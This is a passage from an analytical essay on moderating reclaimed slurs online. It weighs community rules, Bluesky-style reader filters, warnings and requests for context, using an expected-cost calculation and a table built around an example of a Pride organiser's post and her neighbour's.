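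Neumann and colleagues argue that letting a language model apply a community's rules could weaken the community's control over them. Moderators who no longer apply a rule lose practice in interpreting it, and they may start writing rules that suit the model instead of the members. They might also keep the prompt secret so that people can't find ways around it. The paper does not test these risks, but they are particularly relevant to reclaimed slurs, because acceptable use can change faster than anyone updates the prompt.

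Community rules are also hard to apply when someone shares a post outside its community. Suppose the organiser writes in a Pride group that allows "queers", and another member shares her post in a forum for the whole town. If the Pride group's rule still applies to the shared copy, a harasser could write abuse in any lenient group and share it widely. If the town forum's rule applies, the forum may remove her post even though she didn't post it there. The fairest solution is probably to remove the shared copy without penalising her or deleting the original.

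A screenshot is harder to handle because it has no reliable record of where the post came from. The neighbour could post one with the caption "Look what they call themselves" and use her joke to support his complaint.

What people see on Bluesky can also depend on which country they are in. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) describes extra moderation services that apply by default to people who connect from Germany, India, Turkey, Russia or Brazil.

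Local rules can also protect abuse, since a racist group could vote to allow racist slurs. A platform needs some minimum rules that no community can waive, so it still has to decide which uses of a slur are unacceptable everywhere.

### Filters that readers choose

Readers can make some of these decisions themselves. Bluesky's moderators attach labels such as "intolerant" to posts, and the app then applies the reader's setting for that label, or the default. Readers can also subscribe to moderation services run by other people. A drag performer could choose to see posts with the f-slur, while a man who had the word shouted at him at school could hide them.

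This approach suits the disagreement that Chance and colleagues found among members of the same community, because a platform would not have to impose one person's preference on another. But their annotators also answered differently depending on whether they imagined an in-group or out-group author. A reader who accepts a slur only from insiders cannot set a word filter to match that preference. Hiding slurs unless they come from accounts the reader follows might come close, since many people know something about those they follow.

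A filter based on labels also depends on someone applying the labels correctly and in time. If Bluesky wrongly labelled the organiser's post as intolerant, every reader who had chosen to hide such posts would miss it, and she might never find out. In the sample Chou and colleagues studied, more than 80% of labelled posts received their label at least a day after they appeared. By then, most people who would ever see the neighbour's post would probably have seen it.

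A filter hides a post only from the readers who use it. If the neighbour published the organiser's address next to a slur, hiding the post from her would not stop somebody else from turning up at her house. So threats and private information still need a rule that applies to everyone.

### Warnings and requests for context

If a platform can't tell whether a post is abusive, it could put the post behind a warning, show it to fewer people or ask the author what they meant, rather than leave it alone or delete it.

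A simple calculation shows when a warning makes sense. Suppose that removing a harmless post and leaving up a harmful one are equally bad, and give each mistake a cost of 1. A warning on a harmless post costs 0.2 because it annoys the author and puts off some readers. A warning on a harmful post prevents half the damage, leaving a cost of 0.5. If *p* is the probability that the post is harmful, the expected costs are:

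- Leave it up: *p*
- Remove it: 1 − *p*
- Add a warning: 0.2(1 − *p*) + 0.5*p*

If the organiser and her neighbour are equally likely to have written the sentence about the park, *p* is 0.5. Leaving the post up and removing it then each have an expected loss of 0.5, compared with 0.35 for a warning. With these invented figures, a warning is the best choice when *p* is between about 29% and 62%. Removal is better when abuse is more likely than that, and leaving the post up is better when abuse is less likely.

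The result depends on how much a warning hurts. A notice that calls the organiser's post hateful accuses her of hate, and she may find it nearly as insulting as a removal. "This post contains a word that some people find offensive" is more accurate and does not accuse her. But a platform that added even this notice to every reclaimed slur would still be treating the way some people normally talk as a problem.

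Asking for context lets the author explain before the platform acts, rather than on appeal. A useful question would be about the post, for example "What is this about?" The organiser could answer "Our Pride picnic" or add a photograph without stating her sexuality. A user who is not out might still find the question uncomfortable, some people would delete an innocent joke rather than explain it, and the neighbour could lie.

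Bluesky's system includes warnings, but its moderators seem to use them sparingly on text. Chou and colleagues counted 202 posts labelled "intolerant" and only five with the general warning label among about 4.3 million English text posts. No published experiment seems to have measured whether warnings or requests for context reduce mistakes with reclaimed slurs.

### The park post under all five approaches

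The next table compares what could happen to the organiser's post and her neighbour's. The entries are reasoned predictions, not measurements.

| Approach | Wrongful removals | Abuse let through | Data required | Ease of abuse by people pretending to joke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target of the slur | Hers, if the rule covers groups | His, if the rule covers only individuals | The post | Easy: write in the first person |
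| Written policy and conversation | Hers, if the thread gives no clues | His, if the replies seem friendly | The post and its thread | Harder: other people have to play along |
| Community rules | Hers, if someone shares it elsewhere | His, if he posts in a lenient group | Where the post appears | Easy in open groups, harder where moderators know the members |
| Reader's filter | None, though some readers won't see hers | His, for readers who haven't hidden such posts | Labels and readers' settings | Little need to pretend, because the post stays up |
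| Warning or request for context | None, though hers may carry a warning | His, perhaps with a warning | The post and any answer from the author | Easy: invent an explanation |

A platform could combine these approaches by removing slurs when the person they target complains, letting communities allow reclaimed words in their own spaces, and using filters and warnings for the remaining doubtful posts. The organiser's post would then usually stay up, but so would her neighbour's. However, if he posted the same sentence under every photograph of her picnic, moderators could recognise the harassment from his behaviour without knowing whether he was straight.
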